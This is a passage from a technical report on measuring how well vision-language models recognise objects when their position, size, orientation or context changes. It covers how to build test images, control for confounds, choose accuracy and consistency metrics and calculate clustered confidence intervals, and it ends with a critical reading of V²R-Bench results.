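Ding and colleagues retried each failed edit once, which fixed about 20% of them, and excluded the rest. The 30% limit is too generous for a test of position or context, because an editor could repaint a quarter of the background and still pass. If the edit moves an object, the mask also has to cover both its old and new positions.

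Editing images is now cheap, but some edits fail. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 to edit 4,396 of 5,079 images successfully, in about 17 hours and for roughly 643 yuan. At the same rate, the 8,640-image grid would take about 29 hours and cost about 1,100 yuan, but some 1,160 images would be missing. Images of small or out-of-place objects would probably be missing more often, because they are the hardest to generate.

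### Rendering and real photographs

3D rendering is the only artificial method here that can reliably turn an object to show its other side and move its shadow to match. In SynDORBench, a recent example, Yee and colleagues used the graphics program Blender to place one person in a desert, in a field or at a ship wharf. They filmed the scene with a simulated 1080p camera at three distances, from eight directions around the person and four heights, under four kinds of light. They left out other people so that crowding and occlusion couldn't explain a failure.

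The images have 187.5 pixels per metre at a distance of 5.4 metres, 93.8 at 10.8 metres and 43.8 at 23 metres. At these distances, a person 1.7 metres tall and facing the camera would be about 319, 159 and 74 pixels high. These figures come from the camera's geometry, so another tester can reproduce them more easily than a label like "small".

*What's in Common?* (2025) used Unreal Engine, a game engine, to put objects in 16 positions with slight random rotations and recorded each scene from four cameras. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) rendered 36 views, at 30-degree intervals, of each object from Objaverse, a large collection of 3D models. It offset the views by 10 degrees because a view aligned exactly with an object's sides can hide its three-dimensional shape. It also used videos filmed while circling real objects, and these videos are a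 useful check on the rendered views.

The 3D models themselves can cause failures. *BioVLN* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) could name rendered laboratory equipment. From all three viewpoints, it named a biosafety cabinet that had visible vents, seams and labels. It never named a refrigerator or waste bin with nearly uniform surfaces, and identified these as plain geometric shapes. Better lighting improved recognition of moderately textured equipment, such as the centrifuge, but didn't help with the refrigerator or the bin. A tester who used only the refrigerator might blame the viewpoint for a failure caused by the missing texture.

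Rotation tests also require knowing each object's starting orientation. *Global Pose Control for Generative View Synthesis in Normalized Object Coordinate Space* (2026) found tilted objects, objects without a clear front and oversimplified textures even in a version of Objaverse that others had already aligned. If a 3D model of a chair starts tilted by 15 degrees, the base image meant to show it upright is already rotated.

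Some objects look almost the same when rotated. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026), which tests video generators, compares eight views of each object and drops objects, such as balls, whose views look too similar. Dropping these objects from an object-naming test would make models seem more sensitive to rotation than they are across ordinary objects, so it is better to keep them and report their results separately.

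Testers can combine rendering with image generation. *Ultimate3D* (2026) renders an object to fix its angle to the camera, then uses ControlNet, which makes an image generator follow a given shape, to produce a more realistic and varied picture. This improves the textures, but the tester has to check that the object still faces the right way.

To test how much the loss of realism matters, Arnould and colleagues compared models' predictions on real and rendered images and found correlations above 0.9 for six of the eight models. This is encouraging, but the sample had only 80 images, and the benchmark covers chess and poker. Correlation also doesn't detect constant errors, so a model that counted two pieces too few in every rendered image could still have a perfect correlation with its answers on the real ones.

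Composite grids like the one Zhu and colleagues used avoid most of these problems because they move whole photographs. But a composite can't test the same object against different backgrounds without another editing method, and in a 3 × 3 layout each photograph fills at most a ninth of the image. *CIVET* places simple shapes in a 9 × 9 grid, which maps position more finely but doesn't use natural images.

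Photographs taken for the purpose are the most convincing images, but they take the most work to produce. Merlo and colleagues also used VISIONS, a collection of 1,136 indoor photographs based on 165 arrangements in places such as kitchens, offices and churches. The photographers took four main pictures of each arrangement, one for each combination of a fitting or unfitting object on the left or right. Researchers can use these to test whether context matters more on one side, without any generated pixels. A full 864-image grid would be impractical to photograph, so real photographs are best for confirming a few important results from artificial images.

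### Separating size from sharpness

A model may fail to name a small cat because the cat covers too few patches or because it has lost too much detail. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses two resampling procedures to separate these explanations.

The first, downsample-upsample, reduces a 300 × 300 pixel image of a digit to 50 × 50 and then enlarges it to 300 × 300 again. The digit stays the same size but is less sharp, because its detail now comes from a sixth as many pixels along each side.

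The second, crop-upsample, enlarges the digit without adding detail. It cuts the central 100 × 100 pixels out of the 300 × 300 image and enlarges them to 300 × 300, which makes the digit three times as wide.

Zhang and colleagues applied the procedures to numbers of three, five or seven digits on a white background. In the size experiment, they enlarged small text up to 5.5 times. They tested five open models from 2023, and most read larger numbers better even with the original detail held constant, so sharpness alone couldn't explain the effect of size.

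The same idea works for a cat with three images at LLaVA-1.5's input resolution:

| Image | Cat's width | Original detail across the cat |
|---|---|---|
| A: large and sharp | 168 px | 168 px |
| B: large and blurred | 168 px | 34 px |
| C: small | 34 px | 34 px |

To make B, the tester shrinks the cat from A by a factor of five and enlarges it again. The drop in accuracy from A to B shows the effect of losing detail, and the drop from B to C shows the effect of size.

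Cropping a photograph, unlike cropping a digit on white, also removes the surroundings, which would bring back a confound. It is safer to resample the cutout and paste it onto an unchanged background. The tester also has to do this at the model's input resolution. If the cat were 2,000 pixels wide in A, and were reduced to 400 and then enlarged in B, LLaVA-1.5's software would remove nearly all the difference.

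### Other side effects

Large objects don't fit in every position. In a 3 × 3 grid, the cells' centres lie at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 of the frame's width, so a square cutout half as wide as the frame fits only in the central cell. A cutout a third as wide fits in every cell when upright, but turning it 45 degrees makes it 1.41 times as wide, so it then fits only in the centre. Excluding the combinations that don't fit leaves 672 of the 864. Averaging over all sizes may make recognition look better at the centre only because the biggest objects are there, so comparisons between positions should use one size at a time. *What's in Common?* made a similar trade-off between size and placement when it capped the size of its objects to stop them overlapping.

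Rotating a whole image adds borders and can shrink everything in it. Rosenfeld and colleagues enlarged the canvas when they turned images by 30 degrees, to keep the corners visible. For a square image, the canvas must grow by a factor of $\cos 30° + \sin 30° \approx 1.37$. LLaVA-1.5's software then reduces it to 336 pixels again, which leaves every object at 73% of its former width and fills 46% of the picture with border. A changed answer could be due to the rotation, the smaller objects or the border.

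A good control for a rotated image is an upright copy shrunk by the same amount and with the same amount of border. Rotation also blurs the image slightly, because the software interpolates pixels that no longer line up with the grid. Rotating an image by 30 degrees and then back gives an upright picture with at least as much blur. Rotating a cutout before pasting it avoids the borders, and rotating a square image by 90 degrees needs neither borders nor interpolation.

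Rosenfeld and colleagues varied position using cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels, in which the strip that leaves one side of the image reappears on the other. This keeps every pixel, but it creates a seam where the old edges meet and may split an object at the edge in two. A tester can avoid the seam by cropping two overlapping windows from a larger photograph, though each window then contains a strip that the other lacks. If the background is plain, moving only the object is simpler.

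A model's preprocessing can also undo a change to the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues reduced images to 90% of their size, but LLaVA-1.5 resizes every input to a fixed size, so the object ends up almost exactly as large as before. To avoid this, they also made a version with black or white padding that restored the original dimensions. LLaVA-1.5-7B changed 2% of its answers after plain scaling, which mostly reflects sensitivity to resampling rather than object size, and 5% after padded scaling.

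In 3D scenes, changing a single setting can have side effects. *IDEAL-Bench* (2026) scales the lighting with the size of the room, so it warns against using the benchmark to test robustness to light. Moving the camera away from an object makes the object smaller in the image but also brings more of the surroundings into view. Shrinking the 3D model instead keeps the background constant but may make the object unrealistically small for its surroundings.

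### Checking a sample

The first check is to run each model's preprocessing and inspect the resulting images. Software can compare the object's measured position, size and angle with the intended values, confirm that the whole object is inside the frame and list any missing combinations. This catches cropped objects and scale changes that preprocessing has undone before the tester pays for any model answers.

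The content of generated images also needs checking. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses roughly five yes/no questions to check what should have changed in each edit and what should have stayed the same, and rejects the image if a vision-language model gets any of them wrong. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) checks images that a generator has extended beyond their original borders, and discards any that contain extra copies of the target object or that another model judges to be obviously AI-generated. The checking model shouldn't be one of the models under test, or the images will be selected to suit it. Even an independent model may share the tested models' weaknesses, so a person should look at some of the rejected images as well as the accepted ones.

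Next, the tester can run the pipeline without making the intended change, for example by cutting out the cat and pasting it back in the same place, or by asking the generator to replace a laptop with a laptop. If the model's answers change, the editing process is affecting them.

Automatic checks may miss some ambiguous images. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests models on shapes made of blocks. It rejected ambiguous shapes automatically, but an audit after the experiments found one with a block hidden in both views. Removing it changed the models' accuracy by at most one percentage point. Reporting results with and without such an item is better than deleting it without saying so.

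The last check is whether people can still recognise the object. Yee and colleagues collected human judgements on 2,000 of their images, because a person in a night scene can be impossible to see. They trained a classifier on features such as the person's size and contrast with the background, and used it to label the rest of the night images. Fan and colleagues report no human check, so it isn't clear how many of the errors on their smallest targets a person would also have made.

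A simple random sample of 384 images estimates human accuracy to within about five percentage points at 95% confidence ($n = 1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2$). If those images are divided equally among six sizes, there are only 64 of each, and the margin for each size is about 12 points. It therefore makes sense to sample more heavily from the smallest sizes and the most confusing backgrounds. Raters should answer the same question as the model, with "can't tell" as an option, and shouldn't see the base image first, because it would reveal the answer.

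It is useful to show one group of people the full-resolution images and another group the versions produced by the model's preprocessing. If the first group can name the cat and the second can't, the resizing has removed too much detail. If both groups can name it and the model can't, the image is a fair test of the model.

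## Scoring accuracy and consistency

The tester needs to measure both how often the model was right and how much its answers varied across the images, because a model can be consistent but wrong. For example, it might call every cat a dog, wherever the cat is in the image.

For example, a tester shows a model a base image of a cat and three copies in which the cat has moved. The model answers "cat", "cat", "dog" and "cat", so its accuracy is 75%.

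### The V²R-Bench scores

Fan and colleagues define performance consistency as one minus the standard deviation of the model's score across the variations of an image $I$:

$$C_m(I) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\left(M(I_v) - \overline{M}\right)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $M(I_v)$ is the model's score on variation $v$, and $\overline{M}$ is its mean score. If every answer is simply right (1) or wrong (0), and a share $p$ of them are right, the variance is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. The formula then becomes

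$$C = 1 - \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

For the cat answers, $C = 1 - \sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.57$. This is close to the minimum of 0.5, which a model gets when it is right half the time. The scale is also symmetrical, so a model that is right 10% of the time gets the same score, 0.70, as one that is right 90% of the time. A model that is always wrong gets 1, as does one that is always right.

Fan and colleagues also compare the answers with each other, without checking whether they are right. For semantic stability, they turn each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. For token-overlap stability, they divide the number of tokens two answers share by the number that appear in either, and average that:

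$$S_t(I) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of tokens in answer $i$. The four answers in the cat example make 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs. Nine pair a "cat" with a "cat", one pairs the "dog" with itself, and the other six share no tokens, so the score is 10/16 = 0.625. But four of the ten matches compare an answer with itself, which always gives a match. Without those four pairs, the score is 6/12 = 0.5.

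When each answer is also compared with itself, four completely different answers still score 0.25 and nine score 0.11, so scores from tests with different numbers of variations are not comparable. Token overlap also depends heavily on wording. If each word is a token, "cat" and "a cat" score 0.5, while "The animal is a cat" and "The animal is a dog" score 0.67, although only the second pair disagrees about the animal.

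### Models that are consistently wrong

Fan and colleagues' overall robustness score is a weighted combination of consistency, stability and a language model's judgement of the outputs, but they don't give the weights. When they varied position, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (2024) named only 1.7% of objects correctly but scored 96.8 for robustness. LLaVA-OneVision (2024) named 16.0% correctly and got a lower robustness score, 92.9.

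Low accuracy is enough to produce a high consistency score. With 1.7% of answers right, average consistency is at least $1 - \sqrt{0.017 \times 0.983} \approx 0.87$, and it is higher if the right answers are concentrated on a few objects. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's robustness score of 96.8 is therefore almost no evidence that it could recognise objects in different positions.

Text-only models can also be consistently wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) asked models from two frontier families several versions of financial questions and found that 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8. Of these, 77.7%, or almost half of all the wrong answers, were identical in every version. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency among smaller models.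 More advanced models tended to be both accurate and consistent.

A model can also be consistent because it isn't using the image. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tested five configurations of medical vision-language models on chest X-rays. The models whose answers changed least when the question was reworded also most often gave the same answer with the X-ray removed. Comparing the answers to each item with and without the image would reveal this, even when average accuracy looks respectable.

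If a model is reasonably accurate, its consistency on a question still helps indicate whether its answer is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) answered 78.7% of NaturalBench questions correctly, but 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under every visual change. These questions made up 71% of the total, which implies an accuracy of only about 56% on the rest. An unstable answer from this model is therefore a useful warning of error, though stable answers may also be wrong.

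Using a harmonic mean can stop a weak model from scoring well, because the mean stays low if either component is low. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) combines correctness and consistency this way. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, with an accuracy of 1.7% and a robustness of 96.8, the harmonic mean is 3.3. But it is better to report the two numbers separately, because a score of 50 could mean 50 on both or 34 on one and 96 on the other.

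### Counting changed answers

The answer-change rate and image vulnerability are easier to interpret than a standard deviation. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the model's answer to base image $x$ and $\hat{y}(x')$ its answer to a varied copy. *Same Answer, Different Representations* defines the two metrics as follows, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of all pairs of a base image and a varied copy, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of base images:

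$$\text{answer-change rate} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(x,x') \in \mathcal{I}} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x)]$$

$$\text{image vulnerability} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x) \text{ for at least one } x']$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For equivariant questions, the tester should compare $\hat{y}(x')$ with the first answer, adjusted for the change to the image.

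Papers use different names for these measures. *Consistent but Dangerous* uses "flip rate" for the share of items with at least one changed answer, which is image vulnerability in this report. The "instance flip rate" in *Same Answer, Different Representations* is this report's answer-change rate.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use answer entropy, which doesn't depend on a base image. If a share $p_a$ of the answers are $a$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$. It is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they spread over more options. The table gives entropy in bits (logarithms to base 2) and token overlap without self-comparisons. The right answer is always "cat", and the first answer in each row is for the base image.

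| Answers | Accuracy | Consistency | Token overlap | Answer-change rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat, cat, cat | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| cat, cat, dog, cat | 75% | 0.57 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.81 |
| dog, cat, cat, cat | 75% | 0.57 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.81 |
| dog, dog, dog, dog | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| dog, fox, cow, bear | 0% | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2 |

In the last row, consistency is 1 even though no two answers are the same, because all four are wrong. The second and third rows contain the same answers in a different order, but their answer-change rates differ because in the third row the answer that differs from the rest is for the base image. The answer-change rate therefore works best when the base image is a natural reference point, such as an upright object in the centre. If no position is special, entropy is a better choice.

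### What the rate and vulnerability say together

Comparing the answer-change rate with image vulnerability, the share of images with at least one changed answer, shows whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few images. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted each NaturalBench image by eight small distances, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 6% of its answers. If every shift had an independent 6% chance of changing the answer, $1 - 0.94^8 = 39\%$ of images would have at least one changed answer. Only 17% did, so the failures were more concentrated than independent changes would be.

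Failures are therefore concentrated in a minority of images. The answer never changed for 83% of images, while for the rest it changed on an average of $8 \times 0.06 / 0.17 \approx 2.8$ of the eight shifts. *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports almost the same figures for Qwen3-VL-2B (2025) on another benchmark, SEED-Bench, where 6.2% of shifts changed the answer and 16.8% of images were affected, also with eight shifts per image. A sensible next step would be to examine what the affected images have in common.

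Image vulnerability, the share of images for which at least one variation changes the answer, can only stay the same or rise as the tester tries more variations. This makes it hard to compare kinds of variation tested different numbers of times. In the Qwen3-VL-2B results, scaling changed 7.9% of answers, a higher rate than shifting, but affected only 7.9% of images, less than half the share that shifting affected. The two scaling percentages are equal because the researchers tested only one scaled copy of each image. A fair comparison would use the same number of variations of each kind, perhaps by picking one of the eight shifts at random.

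Average accuracy can hide nearly all of these changes in answers. Among 27,944 shifted images in the same study, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.27 percentage points, from 61.7% to 61.4%, although 4.7% of answers switched between right and wrong. Other answers changed from one wrong option to another, which raises the answer-change rate but doesn't affect accuracy.

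### Worst cases

Worst-case accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right under every variation. *DynaMath* (2024) introduced it for visual mathematics, with 501 questions in ten variants each, and also reports the ratio between average and worst-case accuracy. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026), one version of a model was right on 66.1% of DynaMath's variants but got all ten variants right for only 29.1% of the questions. If its errors had been independent, that second figure would have been about 1.6% ($0.661^{10}$), so the errors were concentrated in certain questions.

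Like vulnerability, worst-case accuracy depends on how many variations the tester tries, and requiring every answer to be right is only one possible threshold. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), which shows the same charts and tables in 24 languages, compares ten models on how many items they get right in at least one language and in all 24. The models' ranking depends on how many languages an item must be answered correctly in. For an object test, a graph of the share of objects named correctly in at least one position, at least two, and so on up to all nine would show where the ranking of two models changes.

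The worst-case drop, unlike worst-case accuracy, is the largest fall in average accuracy caused by any single setting. Suppose a model recognises all 100 objects when they are centred, but misses ten of them when they are on the left and a different ten when they are on the right. The worst-case drop is ten percentage points, because the model is 90% accurate on each side, but worst-case accuracy is 80%, because the model misses 20 objects in at least one position.

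Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, report the largest drop in accuracy across 133 image changes, including noise, blur, rotation and flips. For Qwen3-VL-4B (2025), it was 26.3 points from a starting accuracy of 88.4% on MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark. They also count severe failures, where accuracy falls by more than a tenth of its starting value, and found them in only five of the 133 settings (3.8%). Reporting both figures is helpful because the largest drop depends on one extreme setting and tends to be too high, since chance probably contributed to the worst result.

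### How much of the image's benefit is lost

A ten-point drop is more serious if the image was contributing only 15 points to accuracy than if it was contributing 50. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the drop by the visual gain (accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it) and call the result the relative corruption error:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{base}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{varied}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{base}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%$$

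Turning MMBench images upside down with a vertical flip reduced the accuracy of nine open models from 2025 and 2026 by an average of 10.3 points. Their average visual gain, the accuracy added by having an image, was 46.7 points, so the flip removed 10.3 / 46.7 = 22% of that gain. A loss of 100% would mean that the models did no better with the altered image than with no image. Some of the 22% loss may reflect questions whose right answer changes when the image is flipped, since the researchers kept the same answer key.

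On MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge, the same flip lowered the score by 4.2 points, a smaller drop than on MMBench. But the visual gain on MMMU-Pro was only 11.9 points, so the flip removed 35% of it, a larger share than on MMBench.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1 points from seeing the images on the 532 MMMU-Pro questions that Saxena and colleagues used. Treating accuracy with and without images as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 12.5 points for that gain, so a two-point drop could mean a relative loss of anywhere from 16% to 118%. The model's relative corruption error averaged −6.8% over all 133 settings, probably because it hardly used the images rather than because altering them helped. When the gain is this small, the tester should report the drop in points instead.

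Readers also need to check which "RCE" a paper means. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it for relative continuous error. They test 12 image resolutions, add up the absolute changes in accuracy from each resolution to the next, and divide by average accuracy. mPLUG-Owl3 (2024) scored best because its accuracy improved little with resolution, although its average accuracy was the lowest, at 38.5%. The accuracy of MiniCPM-o-2.6 (2025) never fell as resolution rose, but its entire improvement from 36.3% to 58.5% counts as error. Dividing by average accuracy doesn't remove the advantage of a model that performs poorly at every resolution.

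### Variations of one object are not independent

A test with 100 objects and 100 variations of each has 10,000 images, but it provides less information than images of 10,000 different objects would. If a model has trouble with a particular turtle, it will probably fail on many of that turtle's 100 images. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster.

When $n$ objects have $m$ variations each, and the scores on any two variations of the same object have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

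$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 objects, 100 variations of each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198. If the model is 60% accurate, treating the images as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about ±1 percentage point, but the correct margin is about ±7 points.

Adding more variations of each object hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed $n/\rho$, which is 200 here. Ten variations of each object would give 182 with a tenth of the images. Using the full number of images to test 1,000 objects with ten variations each would raise it to about 1,818. A tester with a fixed number of images should therefore usually add objects before positions, as long as there are enough positions to answer the question.

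The correlation has to be estimated from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for clusters, and applies it to results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions translated into several languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. With ten versions of each question, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

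Correlations can also be much lower. *ASyMOB* (2025), an algebra benchmark, has 35,368 variants of 100 original questions. After adjusting for question difficulty and model strength, it estimates that the variants are equivalent to about 1,440 independent questions, many more than the original 100 but far fewer than 35,368. As a result, the typical 95% interval widens from 0.5% to 2.4%.

The simplest way to get correct intervals is to resample by base image, a form of bootstrapping:

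1. Draw base images at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every variation of each image drawn, with the model's answers.
3. Recalculate the metric on this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If a test pastes one cat cutout into five scenes, the tester should resample cats rather than scenes, because all five base images share whatever is peculiar to that cat. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases for the same reason. Resampling works for accuracy, vulnerability, worst-case accuracy and most other metrics without a separate formula for each.

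### Paired comparisons

The same correlation is an advantage when the tester compares two positions, or two models, on the same objects. An unusually hard turtle lowers the score in both positions, so its difficulty mostly cancels out of the difference. For two sets of scores $A$ and $B$ on $n$ objects, the variance of the difference between the means is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A} - \bar{B}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

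Suppose a model is about 60% accurate on the same 100 objects in the centre and in a corner, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results in the two positions. The standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, compared with 6.9 if the tester had used different objects in each position. To get the smaller error, the tester calculates the difference for each object and then averages the differences. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap loses this benefit because it ignores the correlation.

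Paired comparisons still need to allow for clusters. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* compared two versions of a model on DynaMath's 5,010 variants. Version A alone was right on 113 variants and version B alone on 313, so B was ahead by 200 variants, or 3.99 points. Treating the variants as independent pairs would give a margin of about ±0.8 points. The researchers instead resampled the 501 original questions and got an interval of 2.10 to 5.86 points, which is more than twice as wide. B is still clearly better, but a one-point lead would not have been convincing.

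The 0.27-point drop in Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on shifted images is much less certain. Its margin of error would be about ±0.25 points if all 27,944 images were independent, but they include eight shifted versions of each original, so the margin is wider. There is therefore no good evidence that shifting reduces this model's average accuracy, although it clearly changes individual answers. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides functions for such comparisons.

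### The model's own randomness

Many models generate text partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same image. Suppose a model outputs "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time, regardless of where the cat is. Two answers will differ with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$. If each base image has eight shifted copies, about 61% of base images would have at least one copy with a different answer, even though position has no effect.

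Testers can measure how often answers change by chance by sending the unchanged base image as many times as there are variations and calculating the same metrics on the repeats. If shifting changes 20% of answers and repetition alone changes 18%, the shift has had very little effect. These repeats differ from the four runs in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, which each used a different set of 3,500 images. The variation between those runs shows how much the choice of images matters. That study avoided random choices altogether by scoring the probability of each answer option directly.

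Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only prediction noise, but prediction noise can be the larger of the two. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison. Pairing their results by question reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

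Asking each question a few times is usually enough. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times halves it. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds in this case.

Rosenfeld and colleagues turned random sampling off, as many testers do. This makes results easier to reproduce, but the model then always gives its most probable answer, however small its lead. A shift that lowers the probability of "cat" from 51% to 49% counts as a changed answer if "dog" is the only alternative, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% doesn't count. Miller advises against reducing randomness just to reduce noise, and recommends using the probabilities where they are available. The probabilities can also show whether an answer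 changed only because two options were almost equally likely. In one example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, a question about two butterflies, shifts of a few pixels changed the probability greatly.

Using a language model to mark free-text answers adds another source of error, because the marks depend on which model is used and how the tester words its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring this error made standard errors 53 to 70% too small in two applications, on safety and political ideology. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem if the same model marks all of it. When the task is to name objects, testers can avoid the problem almost entirely by checking answers against a fixed list of accepted names.

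### A minimum set of figures

For each model and each kind of variation, a tester should report at least:

- accuracy on the base images and at every level of the variation, such as each position or size;
- accuracy with the image removed, which gives the visual gain;
- the answer-change rate and image vulnerability, with the number of variations per image and separate counts of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes;
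- worst-case accuracy over the same variations;
- the answer-change rate when the base image is simply repeated, unless the scoring involves no randomness;
- the number of distinct objects and base images, with 95% intervals from resampling them, and paired intervals for any comparison between models or positions.

A study should list the exact model version, test date, prompt and sampling settings next to these figures. Consistency, entropy and relative corruption error are optional if the study publishes a file of every model answer with its object, variation and correct answer, because readers can then calculate them. Publishing that file takes little effort and also lets other researchers pair their own model's answers with the original ones.

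## Reading the results on basic recognition

Fan and colleagues tested 21 models on V²R-Bench, and nearly all were bad at naming objects. Depending on which property varied, GPT-4o (2024) correctly named 26.7% to 31.9% of objects and gave the right direction for 69.5% to 79.9% of arrows. Of the 20 open models, 17 correctly named fewer than 10% of objects when position varied. The table shows selected results, in percent.

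| Model | Objects: position | Objects: orientation | Objects: scale | Objects: context | Arrows: lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 31.5 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 26.7 | 69.5–79.9 |
| Molmo-7B-D (2024) | 26.0 | 26.2 | 27.8 | 26.2 | 62.6–64.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (2024) | 16.0 | 17.3 | 24.5 | 17.3 | 44.6–47.4 |
| GLM-4V-9B (2024) | 14.1 | 9.3 | 38.1 | 1.2 | 11.7–27.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B (2024) | 6.3 | 7.1 | 18.2 | 7.1 | 41.2–51.7 |
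| Llama 3.2 11B (2024) | 5.7 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 6.5 | 40.0–51.0 |
| InternVL-Mono (2024) | 5.7 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 6.5 | 40.0–51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 5.6 | 6.4 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 39.9–50.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (2024) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 19.0–21.6 |

The arrow scores are easier to interpret, because the prompt lists the eight possible answers and a random guess is right 12.5% of the time. Most of the models clearly could read some arrows. The object scores are more surprising, because the objects are familiar ones such as a cat, a panda, a car and a plane.

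### The same models on ImageNet

These models did far better on ImageNet, a harder naming task with 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) gave models the list of classes and measured 77.2% accuracy for GPT-4o and 49.2% for Llama 3.2 90B, whose best score on the V²R-Bench objects was 18.2%. GPT-4o still scored 62.5% on ImageNet pictures with common corruptions and 67.3% on sketches. Some models could probably have scored higher, because the researchers put several images in each request to save money, and o4-mini at least was less accurate with larger batches.

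The list of classes doesn't explain the gap. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues also asked models to name ImageNet photographs without a list, giving them only a few sample answers to show how specific to be. They matched each answer to the class name with the most similar text embedding. GPT-4o scored 70.9% and LLaVA-OneVision-72B 62.0%.

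ImageNet photographs usually show their subject large and upright. A fall from 71% to about 30% is therefore to be expected if the variations make objects harder to recognise, but other differences in the V²R-Bench images or their scoring could produce the same fall.

### Variation or general failure

Fan and colleagues write that a "surprising vulnerability to simple visual variations" leads to degraded performance, but their main table gives no baseline accuracy for large, upright, centred objects on a plain background. A model that names every object shown that way and fails on most of the others could average 30%. A model that names 30% of objects however they appear would have the same average, but it wouldn't be sensitive to the variations. The paper plots accuracy by size and position for LLaVA, but not for all 21 models.

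A rough calculation suggests that small object size can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o's 31.9% average. The six object sizes run from half the frame's width down to a twentieth, and three of them are a fifth or more. If each size has the same number of images, GPT-4o named at most 64% of the objects at those three larger sizes, and that assumes it missed every object a tenth of the width or smaller. It probably named some of the small ones too, so its figure for large objects is probably lower, which is hard to reconcile with 71% on open naming of 1,000 ImageNet classes.

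The robustness scores also suggest that the variations did not cause the low accuracy. When orientation varied, GPT-4o scored 100 for robustness in naming objects, but its accuracy was only 29.8%. Robustness combines several measures with unstated weights, but if the weights add up to one and each measure has a maximum of 100, a score of 100 means that rotation made no difference. GPT-4o would then have correctly named only about 30% of upright objects as well. Taken at face value, the results reflect a general failure to name the objects or a fault in the scoring, rather than sensitivity to orientation.

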